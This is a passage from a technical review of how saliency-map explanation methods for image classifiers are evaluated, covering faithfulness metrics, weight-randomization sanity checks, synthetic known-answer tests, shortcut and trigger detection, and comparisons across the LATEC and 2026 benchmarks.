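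None of the faithfulness metrics consistently put all three dummies at the bottom. Pixel flipping and selectivity both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, possibly because hiding scattered pixels disrupts a network faster than hiding one compact region. The central spot came either first or last on Arya's monotonicity metric, depending on the dataset. Unlike the random map, the spot is arguably not a fair dummy for photographs, since the object is usually near the middle and the map will often be partly right by luck.

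The other families of metrics gave fewer unexpected results. The central spot got the best possible max-sensitivity score, as any constant map must. The local Lipschitz estimate ranked the edge detector among the best methods, although edges shift with small changes in the image. The random map did well on model parameter randomization because it changes completely every time, whether or not the weights have changed.

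Stassin and colleagues also checked which metrics duplicate each other. Sparseness and entropy ranked the methods almost identically, with $\tau$ between 0.94 and 1. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity agreed slightly less closely, with $\tau$ between 0.88 and 1. No two faithfulness metrics agreed significantly on every model and dataset. Faithfulness metrics also disagreed in LATEC, where LRP on image data ranked first of 17 methods for sufficiency but eleventh or lower on every other faithfulness metric.

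The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that Poppi and colleagues constructed and that beats leading methods on existing metrics. Average drop, for example, could allow this because a map that gives every pixel the full score leaves the whole image visible, so the output doesn't fall. Poppi and colleagues proposed a replacement metric that gives Fake-CAM a poor score, but this doesn't show that other fake maps would also score poorly.

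Coarse and fine maps may need different tests. *NObSP* (2026) tests Grad-CAM-style maps by deleting regions, on the grounds that hiding single pixels doesn't suit maps with such large cells. A related problem affects language models, where the input is split into words or pieces of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that two methods can remove different amounts of information during the test just because their scores are distributed differently. It corrects for the expected loss so that hiding more of the text doesn't in itself improve or worsen a method's result.

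*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. It bases this on Tomsett and colleagues' finding that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric was often ranked lowest by another. Using several metrics helps less if they share a flaw, and many of the faithfulness metrics here depend on the model's response to images with parts missing. A high score is even weaker evidence when the method was designed to achieve it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimizes maps directly for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so good results on those curves are expected, and a different test is needed to show that the maps are faithful.

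## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

In a known-answer test, the tester sets up the model or the data so that certain features must or cannot affect the output, and then checks whether the saliency map reflects this. The tester can do this by changing the network's weights, its architecture, the images or the training labels.

### Randomizing the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a tester replaces a chest X-ray classifier's weights with random numbers, the classifier can no longer recognise an enlarged heart, so a map that explained how it did so should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* turned this into a procedure. The tester computes a map on the trained network, randomises the top layer, and computes the map again for the same image, then continues down the network until no trained layer is left. At each step, the tester compares the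 new map with the original, for example by rank correlation or by a measure of visual similarity such as SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

In the 2018 experiments, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which makes the maps look tidier and much like the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop, also failed.

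For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Suppose a linear model takes eight pixels as input, four with value 1 and four black ones with value 0. Its trained weights on the bright pixels are 2, −2, 2 and −2, and the random weights that replace them are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Gradient × input gives the black pixels a score of 0 both times. The correlation between the two signed maps is 0, but their absolute values are identical, so a heatmap of absolute values doesn't change. The result was similar for a photograph of a bird and the classifier Inception v3. The bird's outline was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signed rank correlation had dropped to zero almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency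 maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input adds the input's structure to the map regardless of the weights. They warn that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

A second version of the test randomizes the training labels. A network that reaches 95% training accuracy on shuffled labels must have memorized them, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

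Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, and the results vary widely. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests SEAMS, which searches for a mask that leaves the model's output unchanged. On 100 ImageNet photographs, SEAMS maps from the trained and the fully randomized network had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected shared only 4% of their combined area. SplitLRP, a variant of LRP in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), did far worse. After the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, a CNN, were randomized, its maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomizing a small vision transformer destroyed its own method's maps, but supports this only with example pictures.

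The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomizes a medical vision transformer and compares the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine of 0.63. The model's built-in map stayed at 0.96, which looks like a failure to respond to the randomization. But the overlap between its top tenth of patches before and after was only 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure of change for smooth maps with no negative scores. For example, the maps (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11) rank their patches in opposite orders but have a cosine of 0.99. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose signs had all flipped would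 count as unchanged.

### What passing and failing prove

Pure noise does well on the weight test, as the dummy maps showed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why with the formula for SSIM. For patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps, SSIM takes a term that compares their average values and multiplies it by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c}$$

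where $c$ is a small constant. With noise, the covariance is about zero and this factor almost vanishes. Raw gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they probably owe part of their good result to it.

A faithful map can also stay partly the same when layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant even when the layers above are randomized. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed completely.

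Strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive randomization too. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron above once the weights are random. In their experiments, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP changed little under randomization but beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on a deletion test with blurred patches. Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can pass or fail a method but can't rank the methods that pass.

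The task also matters, since a random network may respond to the one centred object in a photograph only because nothing else is there. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one of them, a network received two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to classify the espresso. Guided Backprop passed this test because its maps marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

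For the owner of the chest classifier, I'd still treat a failure as decisive if the map barely changes when every weight is randomized.

 

If a saliency map looks the same for a classifier that has learned nothing, it can't show what the trained classifier learned, even if it happens to mark the right area. This result applies only to the model and task tested. If the map differs, it depends on what the model learned, provided that running the method twice on the unchanged network gives the same map, which rules out noise. The difference doesn't show that the map accurately describes what the model learned.

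### Disconnecting part of the image

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, keep the trained weights and control which parts of the image can reach the output. Their DiFull test puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid and runs each one separately through the network's convolutional layers. Each quarter then gets its own copy of the classification layer. The class score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any importance a map gives them is an error. The result is the share of the map's positive scores that falls in the correct quarter. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform one gets 0.25.

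The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM does this because it gives each feature map a single weight, which it applies at every position. If both corners held the same photograph, Grad-CAM would highlight them equally and couldn't score above 0.5.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, ran DiFull on deeper CNNs with 2,000 maps per method. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ marked both copies of the class. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop scored nearly perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score. RISE did badly because a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels that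 matter. LRP also scored nearly perfectly, but it can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. A tester could therefore build an equivalent network in which LRP gives credit to the disconnected photographs.

DiFull is an easy test for gradient methods, because random scores inside the correct quarter and zeros elsewhere would get a perfect result. When Rao and colleagues used an ordinary connected network on a grid of four different classes, gradient maps put positive scores outside the correct quarter almost as often as inside it. But some of those scores may be faithful, because a connected network can use a dog in one quarter as evidence for a similar breed in another.

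### Synthetic images with a fixed rule

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) uses training data to control what a model learns. Its framework, SMERF, generates small black images that may each contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box, and labels them by a rule. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one complex rule, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present and on the letter if it is not.

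Kim and colleagues trained a CNN on each rule and tested it on new images with every combination of objects. Near-perfect accuracy on every combination shows that the network follows the rule, so the tester knows which objects mattered in each image. A map succeeds if more than half of its total score falls on those objects.

Under the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop did not. Even the better methods shifted some of their scores onto irrelevant objects when the image contained them. Under the five complex rules, Integrated Gradients and LRP barely reached the halfway mark on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every combination for any complex rule, and it did so for just one of the five. With the example rule above, most methods succeeded on images with the small box but no large box,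 and all of them clearly failed when the large box was there. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

| Method | Weight randomization (2018) | DiFull | SMERF, simple rules | SMERF, complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Nearly perfect | Fails | Fails |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Nearly perfect | Fails | Fails |
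| Integrated Gradients | Passes if signs count | Nearly perfect | Succeeds on average | Barely succeeds on average |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Marks both copies | Succeeds on average | Drops further than Integrated Gradients |

SMERF's images of white boxes on a black background look very different from X-rays, so its results may not apply to them. Kim and colleagues argue that real images should be harder, which would make the synthetic results a rough upper bound. To check, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The worst-case results of all the methods were then far below the halfway mark, even under the simple rules.

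This is decent evidence that a method with serious problems on SMERF won't do better on real images. It is weaker evidence that the methods would rank in the same order there. A black background helps any method that multiplies by the pixel's value, because every background pixel automatically gets a score of 0. The plain gradient doesn't get this help, which may partly explain its poor result. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using partly synthetic tasks to compare methods for a particular task. A tester can get even closer to real use by changing only a small part of real images.

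### Planted shortcuts and hidden triggers

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty patients in a training set. A network trained on these images can predict the age group from the tag alone. To check whether a network did this, they added the tag to other X-rays and counted how often the prediction switched to pre-puberty. They classed a model as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

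When the tester knew about the tag or the stripes and chose images that contained them, the maps could confirm that the model relied on them. The maps worked less well for the blur, and they also pointed to a shortcut in models that didn't use it. To simulate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of ordinary images from shortcut models and normal models. The maps were too similar to expose the shortcut reliably. This is a hard test for any saliency method, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, but it is realistic for a user who has no reason to look for tagged X-rays.

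A hidden trigger is a small pattern that someone has deliberately trained a network to respond to with a chosen label. Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the maps from 16 methods with the exact outline of the trigger. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but only one consistently did better than a blank map. A blank map is hard to beat when the measure is average distance per pixel, because small scores on the many pixels outside the trigger add up. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has a distance of 0.05. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.06 has a distance of 0.057, so it does worse than the blank map even though a person would spot the trigger on it at once.

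Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw a different kind of explanation or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants who had no warning about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad didn't help those who had been warned either. Only an explanation based on named concepts helped them, and only for visible shortcuts.

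Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test on made-up heatmaps, an ideal map scored 1.000 for detecting a known shortcut and pure noise scored 0.965. They instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it used a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without, and set aside 30 of each for testing. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for added noise, where guessing would give 50%. It was also right 84 to 90% of the time on images without the shortcut, as long as they came from the shortcut's class.

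So the heatmaps do contain information about shortcuts, although Cardozo and colleagues note that people often can't see it. The owner of a chest classifier would have trouble using that information. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it later had to detect, but the owner has only one model and doesn't know which shortcut to plant in the others.

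## What the comparative benchmarks found

Comparative benchmarks run several saliency methods on the same models and images and score all the maps with the same metrics. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020), an early benchmark led by researchers at Huawei, compared seven methods on two CNNs, ResNet-50 and VGG16, using photographs of everyday objects from two public collections. The methods were the gradient, Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Occlusion, RISE and contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP). CEBP makes one map by passing importance down from the class output through positive weights only, makes a second map the same way from an artificial "not this class" output, and subtracts the second from the first.

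The table gives averages over both networks and both collections. "Bright area" is the share of a map's bright pixels (those above half its maximum) that lie on the object. "Class similarity" is the correlation between the maps for the most and least probable classes. This correlation should be around zero or below. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Method | Insertion area | Bright area | Pointing game | Max-sensitivity | Class similarity |
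|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.282 | 0.435 | 0.536 | 0.168 | 0.461 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.384 | 0.470 | 0.551 | 0.041 | 0.990 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.116 | 0.516 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| CEBP | 0.397 | 0.582 | 0.709 | 0.021 | 0.226 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.389 | 0.512 | 0.014 | −0.099 |
| RISE | 0.434 | 0.217 | 0.750 | 0.002 | −0.239 |

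No method came first in every column. RISE was best in three but had the worst bright-area score, probably because its maps scatter noise across the background. Li and colleagues concluded that users have to choose a method according to their priorities. But Grad-CAM beats the gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients in all five columns, so on these criteria there is no reason to choose any of those three over it.

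Grad-CAM no longer dominates the gradient, Guided Backprop or Integrated Gradients once a further test is included. Li and colleagues pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained a classifier to name the scene. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, so the object gave no clue to the right answer. A good map should therefore give the object less importance than the scenery it covers. The gradient got this wrong in fewer than 1% of images on both ResNet-50 and VGG16. Grad-CAM got it wrong in 9% on ResNet-50 and 20% on VGG16. Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did slightly better than Grad-CAM when averaged over the two networks.

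Grad-CAM's rank on the pasted-object images also depended on the measure. A second classifier was trained to name the object, and a good method should give the object more importance for this classifier than for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM ranked first of the five methods tested when the measure was the difference in average score. It ranked last on ResNet-50 when Li and colleagues used the object's share of the total score, to be fair to methods that produce smaller scores.

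They also used the metrics to search for images that a model had classified correctly for the wrong reason, selecting those with a confident prediction and a good insertion score but a Grad-CAM peak outside the object. In some of these, ResNet-50 had apparently recognised a person by a nearby horse or motorbike, and it also predicted "person" for a photograph that contained only a motorbike. A faithful method scores lower on localization for such images.

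*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight human-annotated datasets for testing saliency methods, including images of lung nodules, pancreatic tumours, luggage X-rays and pet breeds. It covers Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, Occlusion, RISE and a vision transformer's attention. It measures faithfulness by the insertion area, and localization by the pointing game and the overlap between the saliency map and the annotation.

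The annotations mean different things in different datasets. For the lung scans, up to four radiologists marked each nodule, and the reference region is the area that at least half of them marked. For pets, actions and everyday objects, it is the outline of the foreground. The pancreas set has a more serious problem, because its 281 scans with tumours and 80 normal scans come from different archives. A classifier could separate them by how the hospitals made the scans, so a faithful map might not mark the tumour at all.

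### LATEC

LATEC, which Klein and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, covers many more methods and metrics. It has 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity, but none for localization, because measuring that requires annotations. The inputs are images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects described by points in space). Each type of input has three datasets and three models (two CNNs and one transformer). The image datasets are ImageNet photographs, retina scans and aerial views.

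Fourteen of the 17 methods run on every image model, and the other three, all attention methods, run only on the transformer. The images therefore give 3 × (14 + 14 + 17) × 20 = 2,700 combinations of dataset, model, method and metric, and the 3D scans give another 2,700. Three Grad-CAM-type methods are excluded for point clouds, which leaves 3 × (11 + 11 + 14) × 20 = 2,160. Klein and colleagues scored each of the 7,560 total combinations on 50 inputs.

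LATEC converts raw scores to ranks before combining them. A correlation can't exceed 1, but some robustness scores have no upper limit, so a plain average would mostly reflect whichever metric produced the largest numbers. For each metric, LATEC standardises the scores, takes each method's median over the 50 inputs for every dataset and model, averages those medians, and ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 17. For each criterion, it then reports the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

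Expected Gradients, for example, ranks 9, 7, 6, 1, 1 and 1 on the six robustness metrics for images. Its average rank is 4.2 (25/6), the best of any method, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Ranks are easy to compare, but they don't show how far apart the methods are. Methods with max-sensitivities of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.90 would rank 1, 2 and 3, even though the first two are practically equal.

The next table gives the average ranks of some of the methods on images. DeepLIFT passes the difference between each neuron's activity on the image and on a baseline back to the pixels, and DeepLIFT SHAP combines this with Shapley values. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, and chooses the weights so that the result estimates Shapley values.

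| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first method to try, especially when the right baseline isn't obvious. None of the 18 earlier comparisons they found had included it. It ranks first for robustness and near the top for faithfulness, behind DeepLIFT SHAP, but last of 17 methods on all three complexity metrics. Integrated Gradients, which does the same calculation with a single black baseline, ranks third on all three. The black baseline may explain much of the difference, because it gives every black pixel a score of zero, and retina scans have a lot of them.

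Expected Gradients came last on the complexity metrics, so it isn't the best method on every criterion. Those metrics ignore where the scores are, however, so its rank doesn't necessarily mean that people find its maps hard to read. LIME and Kernel SHAP, at the bottom of the table, might have been more faithful and more robust with more than ten masked images per explanation.

### How often the metrics agree

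An average rank is only informative if the metrics behind it roughly agree. On images, Occlusion has an average rank of 9.3, but it is second for faithfulness correlation, third for faithfulness estimate, fifteenth for deletion and sixteenth for pixel flipping. Depending on which of these metrics a researcher reported, Occlusion could appear to be one of the most faithful methods or one of the least.

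A useful comparison is with ranks drawn at random. A random rank between 1 and 17 has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{17^2-1}{12}} = 4.9$$

Integrated Gradients' ranks on the six robustness metrics have a standard deviation of 5.2, slightly higher than random ranks would have. Expected Gradients' ranks are more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

For each method, dataset and image model, Klein and colleagues took the ranks from all the metrics for one criterion and used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether they varied significantly less than random ranks. The ranks did so in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP and Kernel SHAP, but in only about 27% for Occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients).

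The significance threshold was 0.1, so unrelated metrics would still pass about 10% of the time, and 27% is not far above that. Failing the test doesn't prove that the metrics are unrelated, though, because a difference in variance is hard to show with three to eleven ranks. Passing doesn't mean that the method is good, either. Kernel SHAP's metrics agree mostly because nearly all of them rank it close to the bottom.

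Metrics can also agree because they work in nearly the same way. A benchmark with six versions of the deletion test would produce very consistent faithfulness rankings. Klein and colleagues tried to avoid this by including metrics that work in different ways, but the three relative stability metrics still largely duplicate each other.

### The August 2026 benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues used fewer metrics but more models per image. They ran 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers with several kinds of attention, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout and explaining each model's predicted class. The models have between about 9 and 88 million parameters, so differences between them could be due to size as well as design. LATEC pools its models before ranking the methods, whereas this benchmark reports each model separately, so readers can examine the results for a single network.

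These results for ResNet-50 cover eleven methods, because the two attention methods don't run on a CNN. Lower is better for max-sensitivity and time. The times are averages over all eight models, because Nishankar and colleagues didn't report them for ResNet-50 alone.

| Method | Pointing game | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness estimate | Sparseness | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.770 | 0.138 | 0.461 | 32 |
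| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.887 | 0.035 | 0.616 | 480 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.905 | −0.001 | 0.626 | 22.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.344 | 20.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.593 | 40 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.92 | 0.963 | 0.034 | 0.616 | 33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.273 | 0.229 | 0.597 | 26.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.471 | 24.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.938 | 0.160 | 0.509 | 11,011 |
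| RISE | 0.82 | 0.327 | 0.170 | 0.034 | 670 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 1.312 | 0.015 | 0.760 | 1,488 |

No method is best on every measure here either. Grad-CAM has the best faithfulness estimate and ties with VarGrad for first place in the pointing game. Grad-CAM++ is the most robust, LIME has the most concentrated maps, and SmoothGrad is the fastest.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about Expected Gradients

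Expected Gradients, which Nishankar and colleagues call GradientSHAP, is the most robust method in LATEC but ranks tenth of eleven for robustness in this table. Its average robustness rank over all eight models is 8.25 of 11, while RISE has the best average at 2.5. An owner who read only one of the two benchmarks would think the robustness ranking is more settled than it is.

Much of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Nishankar and colleagues measured robustness only by max-sensitivity, and in LATEC, Expected Gradients ranks seventh of 17 on that metric. Its three first places in LATEC are all on the relative stability metrics. Without those three, its average rank would be 7.3, tied with LRP for seventh place, and Guided Backprop would lead with 4.7. If the three count as a single metric, Expected Gradients still leads, but narrowly, with an average rank of 5.75 against 6.33 for the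 next method.

Expected Gradients probably does so well on relative stability because its maps are the least concentrated of all. Pixels with scores near zero can inflate these metrics, and a concentrated map consists mostly of such pixels. The five methods that rank best for complexity all rank eleventh or lower on relative input stability, and the two rankings have a correlation of about −0.6 across the 17 methods. Expected Gradients' first place for robustness and last place for complexity may therefore partly reflect the same property of its maps.

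The choice of metric doesn't fully explain the differences in rankings, however. Eight methods appear both in LATEC's image results and in the ResNet-50 table. On max-sensitivity, Expected Gradients is third of the eight in LATEC but seventh in the August 2026 benchmark. Grad-CAM++ rises from seventh to first.

The mixture of models is one possible cause. LATEC's ranks pool two CNNs with a vision transformer, and on the standard vision transformer in the August 2026 benchmark, Expected Gradients is again third of the eight. Grad-CAM++ is very unstable on that model, which could lower its pooled rank. Rescaling may be another cause. Nishankar and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring it, which can enlarge small changes. The amount of noise added to the image may also matter. When Li and colleagues increased it in a trial on five images, the order of the methods by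 max-sensitivity changed.

Expected Gradients also draws its baselines at random, and fewer draws make the map less repeatable. Klein and colleagues used 40 draws. Without runs that change these settings one at a time, we can't tell how much each contributes.

GradientSHAP's low average max-sensitivity over eight models may be less reliable than its ResNet-50 figure of 0.963. Its reported values for the seven transformers all have a zero in the third decimal place, which is not true of any other method. Those values may have been rounded, or they may come from a separate run.

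The benchmarks also disagree about how SmoothGrad affects robustness and map complexity. Klein and colleagues tried it as an add-on and found that it made the maps less complex but did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. Nishankar and colleagues found that on all eight models it was more robust than the plain gradient, with max-sensitivity on ResNet-50 falling from 0.770 to 0.242, but produced less concentrated maps.

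### Which methods are undominated on ResNet-50

No method is best overall in the ResNet-50 table, but Grad-CAM beats RISE on all five criteria. It scores higher in the pointing game (0.98 against 0.82) and on faithfulness estimate (0.229 against 0.170), is more robust (0.273 against 0.327, where lower is better), produces sparser maps and is about 25 times as fast. RISE is therefore the worse choice however these criteria are weighted. Grad-CAM also matches or beats the gradient, Occlusion and VarGrad on every criterion, although VarGrad ties with it in the pointing game and is only just behind on sparseness (0.593 against 0.597).

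The other seven methods are undominated, some only narrowly. Expected Gradients ties with Integrated Gradients in the pointing game and on sparseness and is slightly worse on the other two quality measures, so it is undominated only because it is faster. LIME is the least robust method, one of the slowest, and weak on faithfulness estimate, but it has the highest sparseness, and a method that is best on any criterion can't be dominated.

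Nishankar and colleagues don't treat sparseness as a measure of quality, because it is biased towards coarse maps. Without sparseness, Grad-CAM also dominates Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and LIME. It doesn't dominate gradient × input, which takes 22.1 milliseconds against Grad-CAM's 26.5, but SmoothGrad does, because it is faster still and better on the other three criteria. Removing the dominated methods leaves three.

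| Criteria | Undominated methods |
|---|---|
| All five | Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIME |
| Without sparseness | SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ |
| Without sparseness, times of 21 to 40 ms counted as equal | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ |

The last row is included because a few milliseconds make no difference to someone reading an X-ray. SmoothGrad stays in the set of three only because it is 3 milliseconds faster than Grad-CAM++. They tie in the pointing game, and Grad-CAM++ is better on the other two criteria. Speed would still be SmoothGrad's only advantage if the energy-based pointing game were used instead, since Grad-CAM++ scores 0.51 on it and SmoothGrad 0.46.

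Neither Grad-CAM nor Grad-CAM++ is better on every measure. Grad-CAM has a better faithfulness estimate (0.229 versus 0.178), though that measure is noisy, and a tiny lead in the pointing game. Grad-CAM++ is more robust, with a max-sensitivity of 0.189 versus 0.273 (lower is better).

The undominated set also depends on which methods the owner can use. If the model's supplier only provides predictions, the owner can't use methods that need gradients or feature maps, including Grad-CAM. Of the three that remain, Occlusion is best in the pointing game, RISE is the most robust and the fastest, and LIME is faster than Occlusion and localizes better than RISE. All three are therefore undominated even if sparseness is left out of the comparison. RISE becomes a reasonable choice, although there is no case for it when all the methods are available.

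The 2020 results support part of this, since Grad-CAM also beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients there on localization, faithfulness and robustness. The results for RISE differ, because in 2020 it was more robust than Grad-CAM and had a marginally better insertion area. LATEC gives less support. In its image results, the plain gradient has a better average robustness rank than Grad-CAM (5.5 against 6.5), mainly because of the relative stability metrics. But in LATEC, too, some methods rank below another on all three criteria. Occlusion and Kernel SHAP have worse average ranks than DeepLIFT SHAP, and LIME has a worse one than LRP.

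### How far the statistics go

These sets use reported averages, and some of the gaps are too small to rely on. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 0.004 for a pointing game score of 0.98 and about 0.012 for a score of 0.82. The gap between Grad-CAM and RISE is therefore real for this network and these photographs, but a gap like the one between 0.98 and 0.97 could easily be chance.

Nishankar and colleagues asked the broader question of whether one method tends to beat another across models. Friedman tests showed significant differences between methods in the pointing game, max-sensitivity and sparseness, but not on either faithfulness metric. They treat the narrowly non-significant result on faithfulness estimate as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the methods are equally faithful.

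They then checked which methods differed from the best one. With $k=11$ methods and $N=8$ models, two average ranks have to be at least

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 3.22\sqrt{\frac{132}{48}} = 5.34$$

places apart, where $q$ is a constant from a statistical table. That is about half of the whole scale from 1 to 11, so only very large differences count.

| Metric | Best average rank | Methods significantly worse than the best |
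|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | SmoothGrad | Gradient, gradient × input |
| Max-sensitivity | RISE | Expected Gradients, LIME |
| Sparseness | LIME | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Occlusion, RISE |

Nishankar and colleagues call only these large differences significant and treat smaller ones as descriptive. They say finer comparisons need more models of each type. More images wouldn't help, because the test treats each model as one observation. They also ran the random parts of the benchmark with a single seed, so the published tables don't show how much the results would change with another seed.

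Klein and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments with different seeds either. They use the spread between metrics as their measure of uncertainty. They also point out that LATEC compares methods with each other and doesn't establish whether any of them is faithful in absolute terms. The method ranked first of 17 could therefore still give a poor account of the model.

In the broader test, RISE has the best average robustness rank over the eight models, but in the ResNet-50 table it is fourth, and Grad-CAM dominates it. Both results can be correct. The second is more relevant to the owner of a ResNet-50, although it comes from photographs and would need checking on the owner's own images.

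## Theoretical reasons for the trade-offs

No method in these benchmarks came first on every criterion, and that would be the normal result even if the criteria had nothing to do with each other. Suppose $n$ methods fall into a random order on each of $k$ criteria, independently. A particular method is first on all of them with probability $(1/n)^k$. Any of the $n$ methods could be that one, so the chance of an overall winner is

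$$n\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^k = n^{1-k}$$

If the rankings on the five criteria in the ResNet-50 table were random and independent, the chance that one of the eleven methods would rank first on all five would be $11^{-4}$, or about 1 in 14,600. An overall winner is likely only if the criteria are strongly correlated. If four of the five always gave the same order, the chance would rise to 1 in 11.

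Random orders also leave most methods undominated. Let $U_k(n)$ be the expected number of undominated methods, with $U_1(n)=1$. Sort the methods by the last criterion. The method in place $i$ is undominated if none of the $i-1$ methods above it beats it on all the other criteria, which has probability $U_{k-1}(i)/i$. Adding these up gives

$$U_k(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_{k-1}(i)}{i}$$

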